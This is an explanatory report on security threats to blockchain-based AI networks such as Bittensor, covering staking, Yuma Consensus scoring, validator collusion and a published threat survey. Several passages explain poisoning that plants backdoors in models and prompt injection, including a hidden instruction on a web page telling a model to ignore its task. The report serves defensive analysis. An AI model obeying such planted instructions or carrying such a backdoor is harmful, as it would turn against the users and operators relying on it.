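# Security risks of blockchain-based AI networks: what carries over from centralised AI and what is new

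## How a blockchain AI network works and who takes part

A blockchain AI network uses a blockchain to record AI work done by independent participants who do not trust one another, and to pay them in the network's own digital token. Participants supply training data, rent out graphics processors, train models, answer users' queries or check one another's results. In centralised AI, one organisation controls the data, the training and the serving of the model. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, put the market value of Bittensor, the largest of these networks, at about $2.12 billion.

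An open network has the same weaknesses as other machine learning systems, such as training data that can be poisoned whether a company or a crowd collects it. It also has a payment system that strangers can try to game. Threats to these networks therefore fall into three groups. Inherited threats exist to the same degree in centralised AI. Amplified threats also exist there, but get worse when anyone can join. New threats could not arise without token rewards, consensus among strangers or open membership.

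### The ledger, the tokens and the bond

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. The computers group transactions into blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of the block before it, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking every later link. A consensus rule determines which block comes next. Bittensor adds a new block every 12 seconds, according to *The network*, a page of its documentation.

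A transaction is pending until it enters a block, and on many chains anyone can read pending transactions. This allows front-running, in which an attacker sees a valuable submission, copies it, and pays a higher fee to get the copy into a block first.

A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that runs when preset conditions are met. It can hold a customer's payment and release it once the scores for a piece of work arrive, without an intermediary. A token is the ledger's unit of account. Networks usually mint new tokens on a schedule to pay participants, and these payments are called emissions.

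Stake is the tokens that participants lock up as a bond, and it usually gives them influence as well. Bittensor is made up of separate task markets called subnets. Bittensor's *Staking/delegation overview* explains that a validator's total stake in a subnet determines both its weight in the scoring and its share of the emissions.

Slashing is the confiscation of part of a participant's stake after proven misbehaviour. On Ethereum, a general-purpose blockchain, validators lose stake and their place in the network for breaking very specific protocol rules, according to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook. Software can check whether a validator broke a precise rule, but it takes judgement to decide whether someone scored a chatbot's answers carelessly. This makes slashing much harder to apply to AI work than to bookkeeping.

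In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to gain votes, rewards or access. Blockchain accounts are anonymous pairs of cryptographic keys, and creating more of them costs almost nothing. Splitting 100 tokens among ten accounts gains the attacker a good deal if the network counts each account equally or pays something to each one, but nothing if influence is strictly proportional to stake.

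Commit–reveal is a defence against copying. A participant first publishes a hash of a message, which fixes the content without disclosing it, and publishes the message itself only when it is too late for others to copy it. Bittensor uses this for validators' scores. In earlier versions, validators revealed their own scores, and Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes how a validator could watch the other scores come out and then withhold its own if publishing them would hurt its standing. The current version encrypts the scores under a time lock that opens automatically, by default after about 72 minutes according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*. Each subnet's owner has to switch the feature on. The delay protects against copying only if the miners' rankings change in the meantime, because otherwise the old scores are as useful to a copier as current ones.

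### One job, from posting to serving

*SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the broadest survey of these networks, divides a model's life into four stages: task proposing, pre-training, training and post-training. Suppose a housing charity wants a language model to answer tenants' questions.

The charity, as the task creator, posts a transaction that states the objective, the data it needs and the criteria for judging the result. On FLock.io, a network for model training, task creators must first qualify by staking tokens, having a record of earlier contributions or having expertise that the community recognises. Newly minted tokens fund tasks that pass verification, and creators must fund any other tasks themselves. However, Lui and colleagues found no network in their survey that had fully decentralised task posting, and most assume some central initiator.

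In a blockchain AI network, a miner is anyone who contributes data, computing, training or model outputs for a reward. In pre-training, some miners supply data, such as tenancy documents, and others rent out hardware. Vana, a data network, has validators estimate how much each contribution improves a model, and ties the contributor's pay to that estimate.

Then comes training. In the formal model that Lui and colleagues give, each miner *i* holds its own copy of the model's parameters, θᵢ, and takes a step that reduces the error Lᵢ on its own data:

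θᵢ′ = θᵢ − η∇Lᵢ(θᵢ)

Here η is the size of the step. The miner sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs, and replaces its copy with a weighted average of what it has:

θᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼθⱼ′

Wᵢⱼ is the weight that miner *i* gives to miner *j*. If the network is connected and the error function is well behaved, all the copies converge on one model without pooling the data. The proof assumes that every neighbour sends the honest result of its own step. If miner *j* sends something else, miner *i* still includes it in the average with the same weight Wᵢⱼ.

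Deployed networks often work differently. On Bittensor, each subnet has its own task, such as answering prompts or storing files. Miners compete on score and don't have to average anything.

Validators do the scoring. On FLock.io, they receive evaluation data from the task creator, test the submitted models and earn rewards based on their accuracy and stake. On Bittensor, the chain collects the scores every 360 blocks and combines them using Yuma Consensus, which weights each validator by stake. Lui and Sun, whose data end just before a major upgrade in February 2025, report that new tokens were split 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator.

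In post-training, the charity's model goes into use. It may answer queries on miners' machines (inference), be sold in a model marketplace, or work inside an agent, a program that makes decisions and acts towards a goal. A tenant who asks a question cannot easily tell whether the machine that answers is running the charity's model or a cheaper one.

### What each party could gain by cheating

Mining means something different in Bittensor than in Bitcoin. Bitcoin's miners add blocks to the chain. Miners in a Bittensor subnet do the AI work, which has nothing to do with blocks, as Bittensor's *questions and answers* point out. Subnet validators grade the miners and don't decide which transactions enter the ledger. An attacker who buys stake in a subnet therefore gains influence over who gets paid, but no power to rewrite the record of payments.

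Task creators can cheat in two main ways. They can put hostile code or unauthorised libraries into the job that miners run on their own machines, because they write that code and nobody regulates it in the networks that Lui and colleagues surveyed. They can also write the specification so that it attracts malicious data or leads the model to behave unsafely. In addition, a creator could leak the evaluation questions to a friendly miner, who then trains a model to answer them and collects the reward.

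Miners who cheat mostly want to free-ride, which means collecting rewards for work they copied or never did. They can submit junk data, upload a slightly altered copy of someone else's model, or charge for a large model while running a small one. A miner with a different motive can poison the model, and may also be paid for the contribution.

Testing many miners takes a validator a lot of work, while copying other validators' scores takes almost none. Because Bittensor rewards validators for agreeing with the stake-weighted majority, a validator that copies can appear to have done the tests. A validator that secretly owns some of the miners can also inflate their scores.

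Delegators lend their stake to a validator and take a share of its earnings. On Bittensor, the validator keeps 18% by default, and its stakers split the rest in proportion to their stake. Delegators do no AI work, so they have little to fake. But their stake adds to the validator's influence, and if the validator copies others' scores or colludes, they share the proceeds without scoring anything themselves. Even honest delegators have reason to consider a validator's yield before the quality of its grading.

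Developers are not on this list, but a Federal Reserve (2024) note on open blockchains counts them as participants and singles out the core developers, who write the protocol and the software that runs it. They set the rules under which all the other participants earn.

### Which trusted party disappears

Federated learning is a middle ground between training by a single company and training on an open network. Participants, often phones or hospitals, train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, which averages them. They all still rely on whoever operates the server.

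| Step | Centralised training run | Federated learning | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The company | The server's operator | In principle anyone; in practice often a central initiator |
| Vetting the data | The company's staff | Nobody inspects raw data; the operator can choose the participants | Validators' scores, backed by stake |
| Supplying hardware | The company or its cloud provider | The participants | Anonymous strangers |
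| Combining updates | The company's servers | The operator's server | The miners themselves, or a contest that validators judge |
| Judging and paying | The company, through contracts | The operator, often with no payment at all | Validators, then the token rules |
| Serving the model | The company | The operator or the participants | Miners whom the user does not know |

Removing the central server does not require a blockchain. In ring arrangements and other peer-to-peer schemes, machines average their results with those of their neighbours, and *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists several systems that have trained or run large models on volunteers' computers this way. Research on such schemes generally assumes that all or nearly all participants cooperate. Lui and colleagues argue that it lacks a way to pay and check participants who are motivated by money.

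The blockchain is meant to fill that gap. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for a decentralised training network, treats auditable rewards as a technical requirement because nodes that cannot verify their credit have no reason to contribute. However, payment also attracts attackers, and few designs have been tested against them. *MAGNET* includes both commit–reveal and slashing, but it reports only unit tests and no trial on a public network with hostile participants.

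### Networks in operation, and what stays off the chain

Most projects specialise. Vana and Ocean deal in data, and Effect AI pays people for small data tasks. Akash and io.net rent out computing power. FLock.io and Templar, which runs on a Bittensor subnet, organise training. Ritual and Chutes, which also runs on Bittensor, serve models. Fetch.ai and Autonolas provide infrastructure for agents.

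The evidence that these networks were still running in 2026 is stronger for some than for others. Barbaccia's *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) counts Bittensor and Akash among the active systems, and *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) describes Bittensor and Effect AI as working services. BTC-Echo's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, a January 2026 article in the German crypto press, names Templar and Chutes among the subnets that received most of Bittensor's emissions. Lui and colleagues' catalogue, which cites web pages from January 2026, lists Vana, Ocean, io.net, FLock.io, Ritual, Fetch.ai and Autonolas, but a listing is weaker evidence than traffic or payments would be.

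BTC-Echo, citing the research group Epoch AI, reported that decentralised training runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than those behind frontier models, but were growing faster.

Almost all of the AI work happens off the blockchain. Models are too big and training is too slow to put on-chain, so ordinary machines store the data, do the computation and grade the results. The chain stores scores, stakes, payments and sometimes hashes of files. On Bittensor, even the rules for grading miners are kept off-chain, in code that the subnet's creator writes. The ledger can therefore show that a validator submitted a score of 0.8, but not whether the validator ran the test.

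Control is often less distributed than the word "decentralised" suggests. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that the Rao Foundation alone operates the machines that produce Bittensor's blocks. Any two of three key holders, all employees of the Opentensor Foundation, can pause or upgrade the chain. Token holders have no say in this because there is no on-chain voting, as Bittensor's *Governance* confirms.

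Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a planned replacement in which the three key holders would first approve a proposal. Up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners could then cancel it by a 51% vote within a day or two; otherwise, it would take effect. The developers had not deployed any part of this system on the main network by mid-2026, and Blockworks cites a roadmap with a target of full decentralisation around December 2027.

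Other projects distribute the hardware but coordinate it centrally. TensorOpera serves models on distributed processors, and *HadAgent* (2026) classifies it as a centrally orchestrated platform with no on-chain checks.

### The case that decentralisation is safer

*Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) presents an early version of the security argument. All three authors worked at Algovera, which funds AI projects through blockchain governance and also paid for the paper. The paper argues from examples without testing its claims, but it discusses its own weak points at some length.

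One claim is that decentralisation removes the single point of failure. When one company holds everybody's data, one bad decision exposes everybody. The paper's example is Facebook supplying user data to an outside firm in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Had each user held the key to their own record, Facebook could not have handed over all the data. But a key controls only the first access, and Lui and colleagues note that a buyer who has paid for a dataset can pass it on. They also warn that participants protect their machines unevenly, so more participants can mean more places to attack. Clifton and colleagues concede that if voters must see dangerous information in order to decide on it, any of them could leak it.

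Shared governance is another argument for blockchain AI networks. In 2018 some 4,000 Google employees petitioned against military use of the company's technology, and management gave up a contract, but the staff had no vote and management could still reverse the decision. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), token holders vote and the outcome is enforceable. However, votes can be bought, and the paper warns that a coordinated group could acquire enough tokens to capture a DAO and its treasury. It classes this as a Sybil attack, although a group can buy a majority without fake identities, though fake identities would make the purchase harder to notice. An informal survey cited in the paper found that 79% of 422 DAO participants were men between 20 and 40, which casts doubt on the hope that open governance will represent everyone whom AI affects. Bittensor once had a voting senate,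 drawn from the participants with the largest stakes, but according to Bittensor's documentation the software no longer includes it, and the three key holders now decide on upgrades without a wider vote.

The audit trail is the strongest of the claims. If developers log data changes, retraining and code updates on a ledger that no single party can edit, outsiders can reconstruct what happened. A public log of accidents could also help AI as shared accident data have helped aviation. Clifton and colleagues caution that this requires a network strong enough to resist tampering, and note that people mistake immutability for unbreakable security.

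An unchangeable record proves what somebody submitted and when, but not whether the submission was sound. If a miner uploads a thousand tenancy documents, fifty of them doctored, the ledger will hold an accurate and permanent entry for all thousand. Those entries help an investigator who already suspects the miner, if the account can be traced to a person, but they don't keep the doctored documents out of the model. Lui and colleagues likewise argue that stopping poisoning in general requires separate detection or a method of combining updates that limits how much any one contributor can change the result.

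## The published map of threats by lifecycle stage

The survey that supplied the four lifecycle stages also lists the threats at each one. Lui and colleagues first posted it in November 2024, and the details below come from the fifth version, dated 8 February 2026. The "SoK" in its title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of computer security paper that organises existing research.

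### How the authors built it

Lui and colleagues reviewed more than 50 projects. For each one, they recorded which stages it serves, what it uses the blockchain for, whether participants stake tokens, and what is supposed to guarantee security. For about ten projects, the security entry is only "on-chain consensus". Since consensus doesn't check the AI work, a user can learn little from these entries about the quality of the results.

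The paper then sorts the threats it collected into two groups, those shared with centralised AI and those unique to decentralised AI. To show that a threat is feasible, it often cites attacks that other researchers carried out on conventional systems. Under poisoning, for instance, it cites attacks on medical image models and on models that learn from graphs. Such work shows that the attacks succeed against machine learning in general, but not how often anyone tries them on a blockchain AI network or whether they would get past the validators.

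Five of the eight authors on the first version of Lui and colleagues' survey are affiliated with FLock.io, as are at least three on the 2026 revision. The survey uses FLock.io as an example of how to keep out malicious task creators, and it devotes an appendix to the security problems of Bittensor, a competitor that also hosts model training. Several authors therefore have a stake in one of the two projects. This doesn't make the criticism of Bittensor wrong, since the account of its main security breach relies on a report by Bittensor's own developers.

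Lui and colleagues define "decentralised" loosely. A system qualifies if it decentralises some or all of five things: data, computing, model ownership, incentives and governance. Their catalogue includes Prime Intellect, a training project that relies on a central server, with no mention of a blockchain in its design. A threat that is "unique to decentralised AI", such as front-running tasks posted to a blockchain, may therefore be absent from many systems under that name.

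### The threats at each stage

The survey's summary table has sixteen rows and appears to mark twelve threats as shared with centralised AI and four as specific to decentralised systems. The survey puts threats at the task-proposing stage in an appendix because that stage hardly exists yet in decentralised form.

At the task-proposing stage, an attacker could front-run the housing charity's proposal to claim the reward for it. The survey groups this with miner-extractable value (MEV), the profit someone can make by influencing the order of transactions. It also lists Sybil attacks on votes and rewards, and the malicious specifications and hostile code a dishonest task creator could supply.

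Even an honest task creator on a public ledger has to decide which parts of the specification everyone may see. Miners need to know what counts as a good answer, but if the proposal contains the evaluation prompts or reference templates, they can prepare for the test without improving at the task. A company, by contrast, can keep its test questions on an internal server.

Pre-training uses data and hardware from strangers. Poisoned samples can lower a model's quality or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Attackers can also use membership inference to work out whether a particular record, such as one tenant's letter, was in the training set, or reconstruction to recover some of the data's content.

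In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat only as information. The text may be in the training data or in a document that the model looks up while answering (retrieval-augmented generation). For example, a web page about rent arrears might contain an instruction for the model to ignore its original task.

Graphics processors can leak information between jobs. Data may remain in memory after a job ends, and one program can sometimes infer what another is doing from side effects such as timing. Lui and colleagues cite research that found leaks even between hardware partitions meant to keep users apart. They treat untrusted devices as a separate problem. A cloud provider can audit the drivers and firmware on its machines, but an anonymous miner may be running an older, less secure version of the system software.

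Free-riding is the main worry in training. Once the charity's model is in use, the threats include swapping it for a cheaper one and model extraction, in which a competitor queries the model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers.

The survey's two-way labels have no category for a threat that exists in both settings but is worse in one. The table below classifies the threats just described, a selection from the survey, as inherited, amplified or new.

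| Stage | Threat | Label in Lui and colleagues | Sorted as | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task proposing | Front-running a proposal | None | New | It requires public pending transactions and a reward for being first |
| Task proposing | Fake accounts and collusion in votes or rewards | None | New | A company doesn't let anonymous accounts vote on its tasks |
| Task proposing | Poisoned specification | None | Amplified | An employee could write one, but a company knows its employees |
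| Task proposing | Hostile code in the job | None | Amplified | Companies also import bad code, but miners run code from strangers |
| Task proposing | Leaked evaluation material | None | Amplified | Leaks spoil any test, and here they also win tokens |
| Pre-training | Data poisoning and backdoors | Shared | Amplified | Strangers can submit data directly and may be paid for it |
| Pre-training | Membership inference | Shared | Inherited | The attacker can work from the finished model, whoever trained it |
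| Pre-training | Reconstruction of private data | Shared | Amplified | Miners who exchange updates show them to strangers |
| Pre-training | Prompt-injected text | Text: shared. Table: decentralised only | Inherited | Companies' models read outside documents too |
| Pre-training | Leaks from shared processors | Text: unique. Table: shared | Amplified | Cloud customers share chips, but a known firm runs them |
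| Pre-training | Untrusted devices | Text: unique. Table: shared | Amplified | No operator can inspect every machine |
| Training | Free-riding | Text: unique. Table: shared | Amplified | Contractors can cheat, but they have contracts and names |
| Post-training | Model extraction | Described as worse in decentralised systems | Amplified | No single operator sees all the queries |
| Post-training | Substitution of a cheaper model | Text: unique. Table: no row | Amplified | Closed services can do it, but many unknown miners have the chance here |

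### Where the labels conflict

In the text of their survey, Lui and colleagues describe leaky processors, untrusted devices and free-riding as unique to decentralised AI, but their summary table appears to mark all three as shared. Under the heading for unique threats, they write that processor leakage is "exacerbated" when untrusted nodes share the hardware, and that untrusted devices become "more critical". The inconsistency may have arisen because both phrases describe an old problem that got worse, and either of the survey's two labels is defensible for such a problem.

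Free-riding depends on rewards, so it can also happen in centralised AI, where firms pay for work. A firm that hires people to label images may receive random labels, but it can refuse to pay, end the contract or sue. Blockchain-based networks face a new difficulty in keeping cheats out, because participants are often identified only by an account address and a cheat can return under another one.

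Prompt-injected text has the reverse problem. The survey's text lists it among the shared threats, but the table appears to mark it as decentralised only. The survey's text is right, because any company whose model reads web pages or customers' emails takes in words from strangers, and a hidden instruction can work whether the computer reading it belongs to a company or a miner. The threat is arguably amplified on a network that pays people to submit documents, because an attacker no longer has to wait for the model to find the page. That depends on how the network collects its text, though, and most of the exposure exists without a blockchain.

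The text also calls unverifiable inference, in which a user cannot check that the promised model produced the answer, unique to decentralised AI. But the survey earlier presents it as a weakness of centralised AI, with the example of a provider that charges for OpenAI's premium o1-preview model and secretly runs something like the much older GPT-3. Some decentralised systems offer users more ways to check than an ordinary closed service does, and could be safer in this respect if the checks work. In a network without such checks, it is still reasonable to call the threat amplified, because the customer has to trust whichever miner answers and can't rely on a company's reputation.

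"Shared" is also an unsatisfactory label for data poisoning. Lui and colleagues use it in their main text, but they introduce their own poisoning experiment by saying that open participation makes the threat particularly pressing. Companies do collect data from the open web, where anybody can plant poisoned data, but they can also buy licensed material, hire reviewers and exclude a supplier. A network that admits everyone gives up some of those options before training begins.

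Whether a threat is inherited, amplified or new affects which defences are worth trying. For an inherited threat, a network can use the same defence as a company. Amplified threats are harder because the usual defence often depends on a central operator. For example, a company that suspects model extraction can limit how many questions each customer asks and tie each customer to a payment card. The same limit does little on a network where the attacker can open a hundred accounts. New threats mostly concern the rules for voting and payment, so better machine learning alone won't remove them.

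### Threats that belong to no single stage

A lifecycle map is convenient for someone who runs one stage. For example, the person in charge of data intake can look up poisoning and ignore model extraction. The map is less useful for threats that arise from the parts all stages share.

Validators are one of those parts, because networks use them to score data, trained models and answers. If a group of validators colludes, it can approve bad data, pay its own miners and vouch for a false answer. A stage-by-stage list would show these as several problems with several defences, although the same group causes them all using the same stake. Validator collusion is a new threat because it exploits the rule that independent scorers decide who gets paid.

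The overlap is visible in the survey's formal model, which describes a network as ten components. Some belong mainly to one stage, such as *P*, the rule that turns a proposed task into a training objective. But Γ, the governance function, covers protocol updates, task allocation, validator selection and dispute resolution at every stage. Whoever controls Γ can change the conditions under which all the other defences operate. Lui and colleagues discuss such control mainly in their appendix on Bittensor, whose team temporarily halted all transactions after a theft in July 2024. A small team can also stop the whole system in centralised AI, so this weakness is inherited. Buying enough votes to take over a network is more like a hostile takeover of a company, but the threat is amplified because the buyer can hide behind many accounts.

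The theft began with a malicious software package that stole users' private keys, the secrets that control their tokens. It did not depend on a lifecycle stage, because miners, validators and delegators could all install the package and lose their tokens. Software supply-chain attacks also hit ordinary companies, so this method of attack carries over from centralised systems. The damage can be greater on a blockchain because whoever holds the key can move the money at once and no bank can reverse the transfer.

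Lui and colleagues propose a committee of validators to review the code that task creators send to miners. They argue that collusion would be difficult because approval would need agreement across many independent nodes, and they also suggest selecting reviewers at random and penalising collusion. Their argument depends on the nodes being independent, which neither anonymous accounts nor stake-weighted votes can guarantee. Random selection helps against a few dishonest reviewers in a large pool, but much less if one owner has filled the pool with their own accounts.

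Copying also occurs at several stages, and the target can be a pending task, a trained model or a validator's scores. In each case the copier profits because someone else's work becomes visible before the network has decided who deserves the reward. The survey tests commit–reveal against front-running and again against model theft, treating them as separate problems. A map arranged by mechanism would group all these attacks together and show that the timing of disclosure matters in each.

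Finally, an attack can start in one stage and cause harm in another. An attacker might use a training document to plant a backdoor in a model, and the trigger might not appear until the model runs inside an agent that can spend money. The data validators would have approved the document long before, and the agent's operator might never have seen it. Lui and colleagues compare the risks of depending on off-chain parts with those in decentralised finance, where the failure of one program can spread to others that rely on it. They leave the size of this risk as an open question.

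### A map drawn from components

Another way to look for threats is to start with a system's parts and the messages between them. *A Threat-Driven Empirical Analysis of Proof-of-Intelligence* (Saenz Pisco, 2026) does this for a simplified version of Bittensor. It is a bachelor's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, carried out with Fraunhofer AISEC, a German applied security research institute. Proof-of-Intelligence is the idea of using AI tasks in place of the hash puzzles that secure networks such as Bitcoin.

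The method begins with a diagram of the components and the data that flows between them. The analyst then goes through the diagram with two checklists. STRIDE covers security: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised powers). LINDDUN covers privacy: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. For example, an analyst applying STRIDE to the connection that carries a validator's scores to the chain would ask whether an outsider could send scores in the validator's name, alter them on the way or stop them from arriving.

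A blockchain's permanent ledger makes it harder for a miner to deny having submitted a file, which reduces a threat on the STRIDE checklist. It also makes it harder for people to deny things they would rather keep private, which worsens a threat on the LINDDUN checklist. This conflict can be easy to miss on a lifecycle map, because the same record is a defence at one stage but a privacy risk for as long as the ledger exists.

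Saenz Pisco identified 19 threats and ranked them by impact and feasibility. Comparing that total with the survey's 16 rows isn't very useful, because Saenz Pisco counted threats to components and connections, while the survey's rows are threats at lifecycle stages. The ranking is more useful because it helps developers decide which threats to deal with first.

STRIDE comes from software security, where an attacker usually breaks a rule, so it fits poorly with attacks that the protocol allows. Someone who buys a large stake and votes for friends may have followed every rule. An analyst can stretch the "elevation of privilege" category to cover this, but the checklist offers no way to work out how much stake is dangerous. To work that out, Saenz Pisco built an agent-based model, which simulates individual workers and validators, each following their own rules of behaviour.

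In the simulation, the network withstood cheating by half of the workers, whether they returned random outputs to save effort or deliberately supplied wrong labels, but only while the validators were honest. Consensus failed when colluding validators held 40% of the stake, which is less than the majority people often assume an attacker needs to compromise a blockchain. On Bittensor itself, such a failure would distort the payments but leave the ledger intact.

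A random answer is about the easiest kind of cheating to detect, and a worker who copies a good answer would be a harder test. The 40% figure comes from a simplified simulation of a fully connected network, so it is not a measured threshold for Bittensor. The results still show that the scoring contained cheating by workers, an amplified version of an old threat, while validator collusion, a new threat, disabled the scoring that was supposed to contain the others.

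The privacy results concern networks in which participants exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust a model in response to each participant's data. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the data from these numbers. Saenz Pisco found that dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model, doesn't sufficiently protect the data against a newer attack that adapts to dropout. Local differential privacy, in which each participant adds random noise before sending anything, can protect the data, but it severely reduced the quality of the resulting model.

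Saenz Pisco concludes that the design can support a market for non-sensitive tasks but is not private or resistant to collusion enough for high-stakes work. If that is right, the housing charity could use such a network to train a model on published tenancy law, but should not train it on tenants' case files.

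## Models of how validators score work, and how scoring is attacked

A Bitcoin miner proves its work by finding a number that, combined with the contents of a block, produces a hash below a set target. Finding the number takes an enormous number of guesses, but any computer can check it with a single calculation, so nobody has to trust the checker. No such calculation can check the answers of the housing charity's model. If a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, two competent people can disagree about which of two answers is better. A validator who prefers the worse answer may be corrupt or careless, or may simply have a different opinion.

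*Yuma Consensus*, Bittensor's technical page on its scoring rule, compares judging work on Bittensor with judging other kinds of work. A storage network such as Filecoin can require cryptographic proof that a miner still holds a file. On websites where people vote on one another's articles, quality is a matter of opinion, but readers have time to spot and report abuse. Bittensor's subnets produce far too much output for anyone to read. Validators also test miners on different tasks, so even honest scores differ, which makes a dishonest score easier to hide.

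Some AI work is easier to check than other work. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a design for distributed training, a validator reruns part of a miner's training and compares the results. This takes a lot of computing, so IOTA keeps each check as short as possible to cover more miners. A validator can score a weather forecast once the day has passed. A summary or a generated image has no correct answer to compare with, so the miner's pay depends on the evaluator's judgement. An attacker who controls the evaluator, or knows what it rewards, can then earn tokens without doing the work.

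### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into pay

Yuma Consensus is the only security guarantee Lui and colleagues' catalogue lists for Bittensor. It runs separately in each subnet. Let Sᵢ be validator *i*'s share of the active stake, and let Wᵢⱼ be the score (which Bittensor calls a weight) that validator *i* gives to miner *j*. Each validator's scores add up to 1, so a validator can raise one miner's score only by lowering others.

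For each miner, the chain finds a consensus level Cⱼ. This is the highest score that validators with at least a fraction κ of the stake support:

Cⱼ = the largest w for which Σᵢ Sᵢ · [Wᵢⱼ ≥ w] ≥ κ

The square bracket equals 1 if validator *i* gave the miner w or more, and 0 otherwise. By default κ is 0.5, which makes Cⱼ a median weighted by stake. The chain then clips any score above that level:

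W′ᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

A miner's rank Rⱼ is the stake-weighted sum of its clipped scores. Its share Mⱼ of the miners' rewards is its rank divided by the ranks of all miners together:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ SᵢW′ᵢⱼ  and  Mⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ

Validators earn through bonds, which are claims on the success of the miners they scored. The calculation starts from another adjusted score:

W″ᵢⱼ = (1 − β)Wᵢⱼ + βW′ᵢⱼ

β is the bonds penalty, a number between 0 and 1. At the default of 1, a score above the consensus level earns the validator nothing extra. The validator's new bond with a miner is its share of all the stake-weighted support for that miner:

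ΔBᵢⱼ = SᵢW″ᵢⱼ / Σₖ SₖW″ₖⱼ

The chain blends the new bond with the old one, and α sets how much the new one counts:

Bᵢⱼ = αΔBᵢⱼ + (1 − α) × (previous Bᵢⱼ)

With α typically at 10%, a validator who backs a good miner early keeps an advantage for some time. The validator's share Vᵢ of the validators' rewards is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by the miner's share:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ BᵢⱼMⱼ

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a newer version in which each pair of validator and miner has its own α for blending, so some bonds can adjust faster than others.

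### A colluding validator, with and without a majority

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. The first two each give miner A a score of 0.8 and miner B a score of 0.2. The third colludes with B and gives A 0 and B 1. Under a plain stake-weighted average, B would receive 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 40% of the miners' rewards.

Under Yuma, only 25% of the stake backs a score above 0.2 for B, so the chain cuts the colluder's score of 1 to 0.2. B's rank becomes 0.2 and A's is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so B's share falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. This matches the rule in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* guide, updated in August 2026, that the chain reduces the scores given by the more generous half of validators, measured by stake, to the level that the less generous half accepts.

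The table also includes an honest case for comparison and a case in which the colluder holds 60%. The last column assumes β = 1 and scores that have stayed the same long enough for the bonds to settle.

| Third validator | Consensus level for A | Consensus level for B | B's share without clipping | B's share with clipping | Third validator's share of validator rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 25% of stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
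| Colluding, 25% of stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Colluding, 60% of stake | 0 | 1 | 68% | 100% | 88% |

With 25% of the stake, the colluder still raises B's share of miner rewards from 20% to 25%. Yuma cuts scores that are too high but does not raise scores that are too low, so the colluder's zero for A counts. The attack loses money, however, because it reduces the colluder's validator rewards by more than it adds to B's. Miners and validators as groups receive equal amounts, so a colluder who owns B collects 15.6% of the combined rewards by cheating, compared with 22.5% by scoring honestly.

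Bittensor's documentation calls this penalty slashing, but the formulas only reduce a validator's claim on new rewards. The colluder keeps all the tokens it staked and can try again.

With 60% of the stake, the colluder sets the consensus level for both miners. The chain therefore clips the honest validators' score of 0.8 for A to zero, and B gets everything. Without clipping, A would have kept 32%. The rule that protects an honest majority from a minority also lets a dishonest majority override everyone else's scores.

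### Capturing the scores without touching the ledger

The colluder with 60% cannot reverse a payment or spend the same tokens twice. Lui and Sun define a 51% attack as the power to censor, reorder or reverse transactions, but then count the wallets needed for a majority of the stake in each subnet. Such a majority controls only the subnet's scoring. They found that stake is concentrated enough for a handful of wallets to take over the scoring in most subnets.

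An attack on scoring is also harder to detect afterwards than a rewrite of Bitcoin's recent history. If someone rewrites that history, other participants can see that confirmed payments have disappeared. After an attack on scoring, every transaction is valid and the ledger correctly records that B received all the rewards, so an observer would have to test the miners again to find anything wrong.

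A group may not need a majority of the stake at the start. Bittensor's developers simulated subnets with 512 participants, 64 of them validators, and divided the participants into an honest side and a single cartel. New rewards become stake, so the honest side keeps its share of the stake only if it earns at least that share of the rewards. The developers measured how much of the useful work honest miners must produce for this to happen.

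To stop a cartel with the other 40% from gaining a majority, an honest side with 60% of the stake had to produce 60% of the useful work when validators on each side scored alike. The requirement rose to 67% when scores varied by a fifth of their average, and to 73% when they varied by two fifths, because a wider spread hides more favouritism. The developers summarise the worst case as a "40% stake + 30% utility attack", in which a cartel with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work can grow into a majority. They report that scores on real subnets usually vary by between one and two fifths of their average.

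The same simulation supports two of the default settings. Setting β to 0 instead of 1 raised the honest side's requirement from 73% to 78%. Raising κ to 0.6 removed all protection whenever honest validators held less than 60% of the stake. The developers were testing their own rule, and they assumed that every validator outside the cartel does its own evaluation.

### Why it pays to copy other validators

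Other networks also pay validators for agreement. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) describes validator rewards that grow with stake and shrink as a validator's scores move away from the stake-weighted consensus. *PolyLink* (2025), a platform for running language models on many small devices, penalises disagreement more harshly by confiscating part of the stake of any validator whose score differs from the median by more than a set threshold. This rule can punish dishonest validators, but it can also punish an expert who notices a fault that the others missed.

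A median is harder to move than an average. If four evaluators give a score of 0.2 and a fifth gives 1, the average is 0.36 but the median is still 0.2. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) considers evaluators who inflate scores, sabotage rivals, add noise or cheat only occasionally, and finds that a simple average is fragile.

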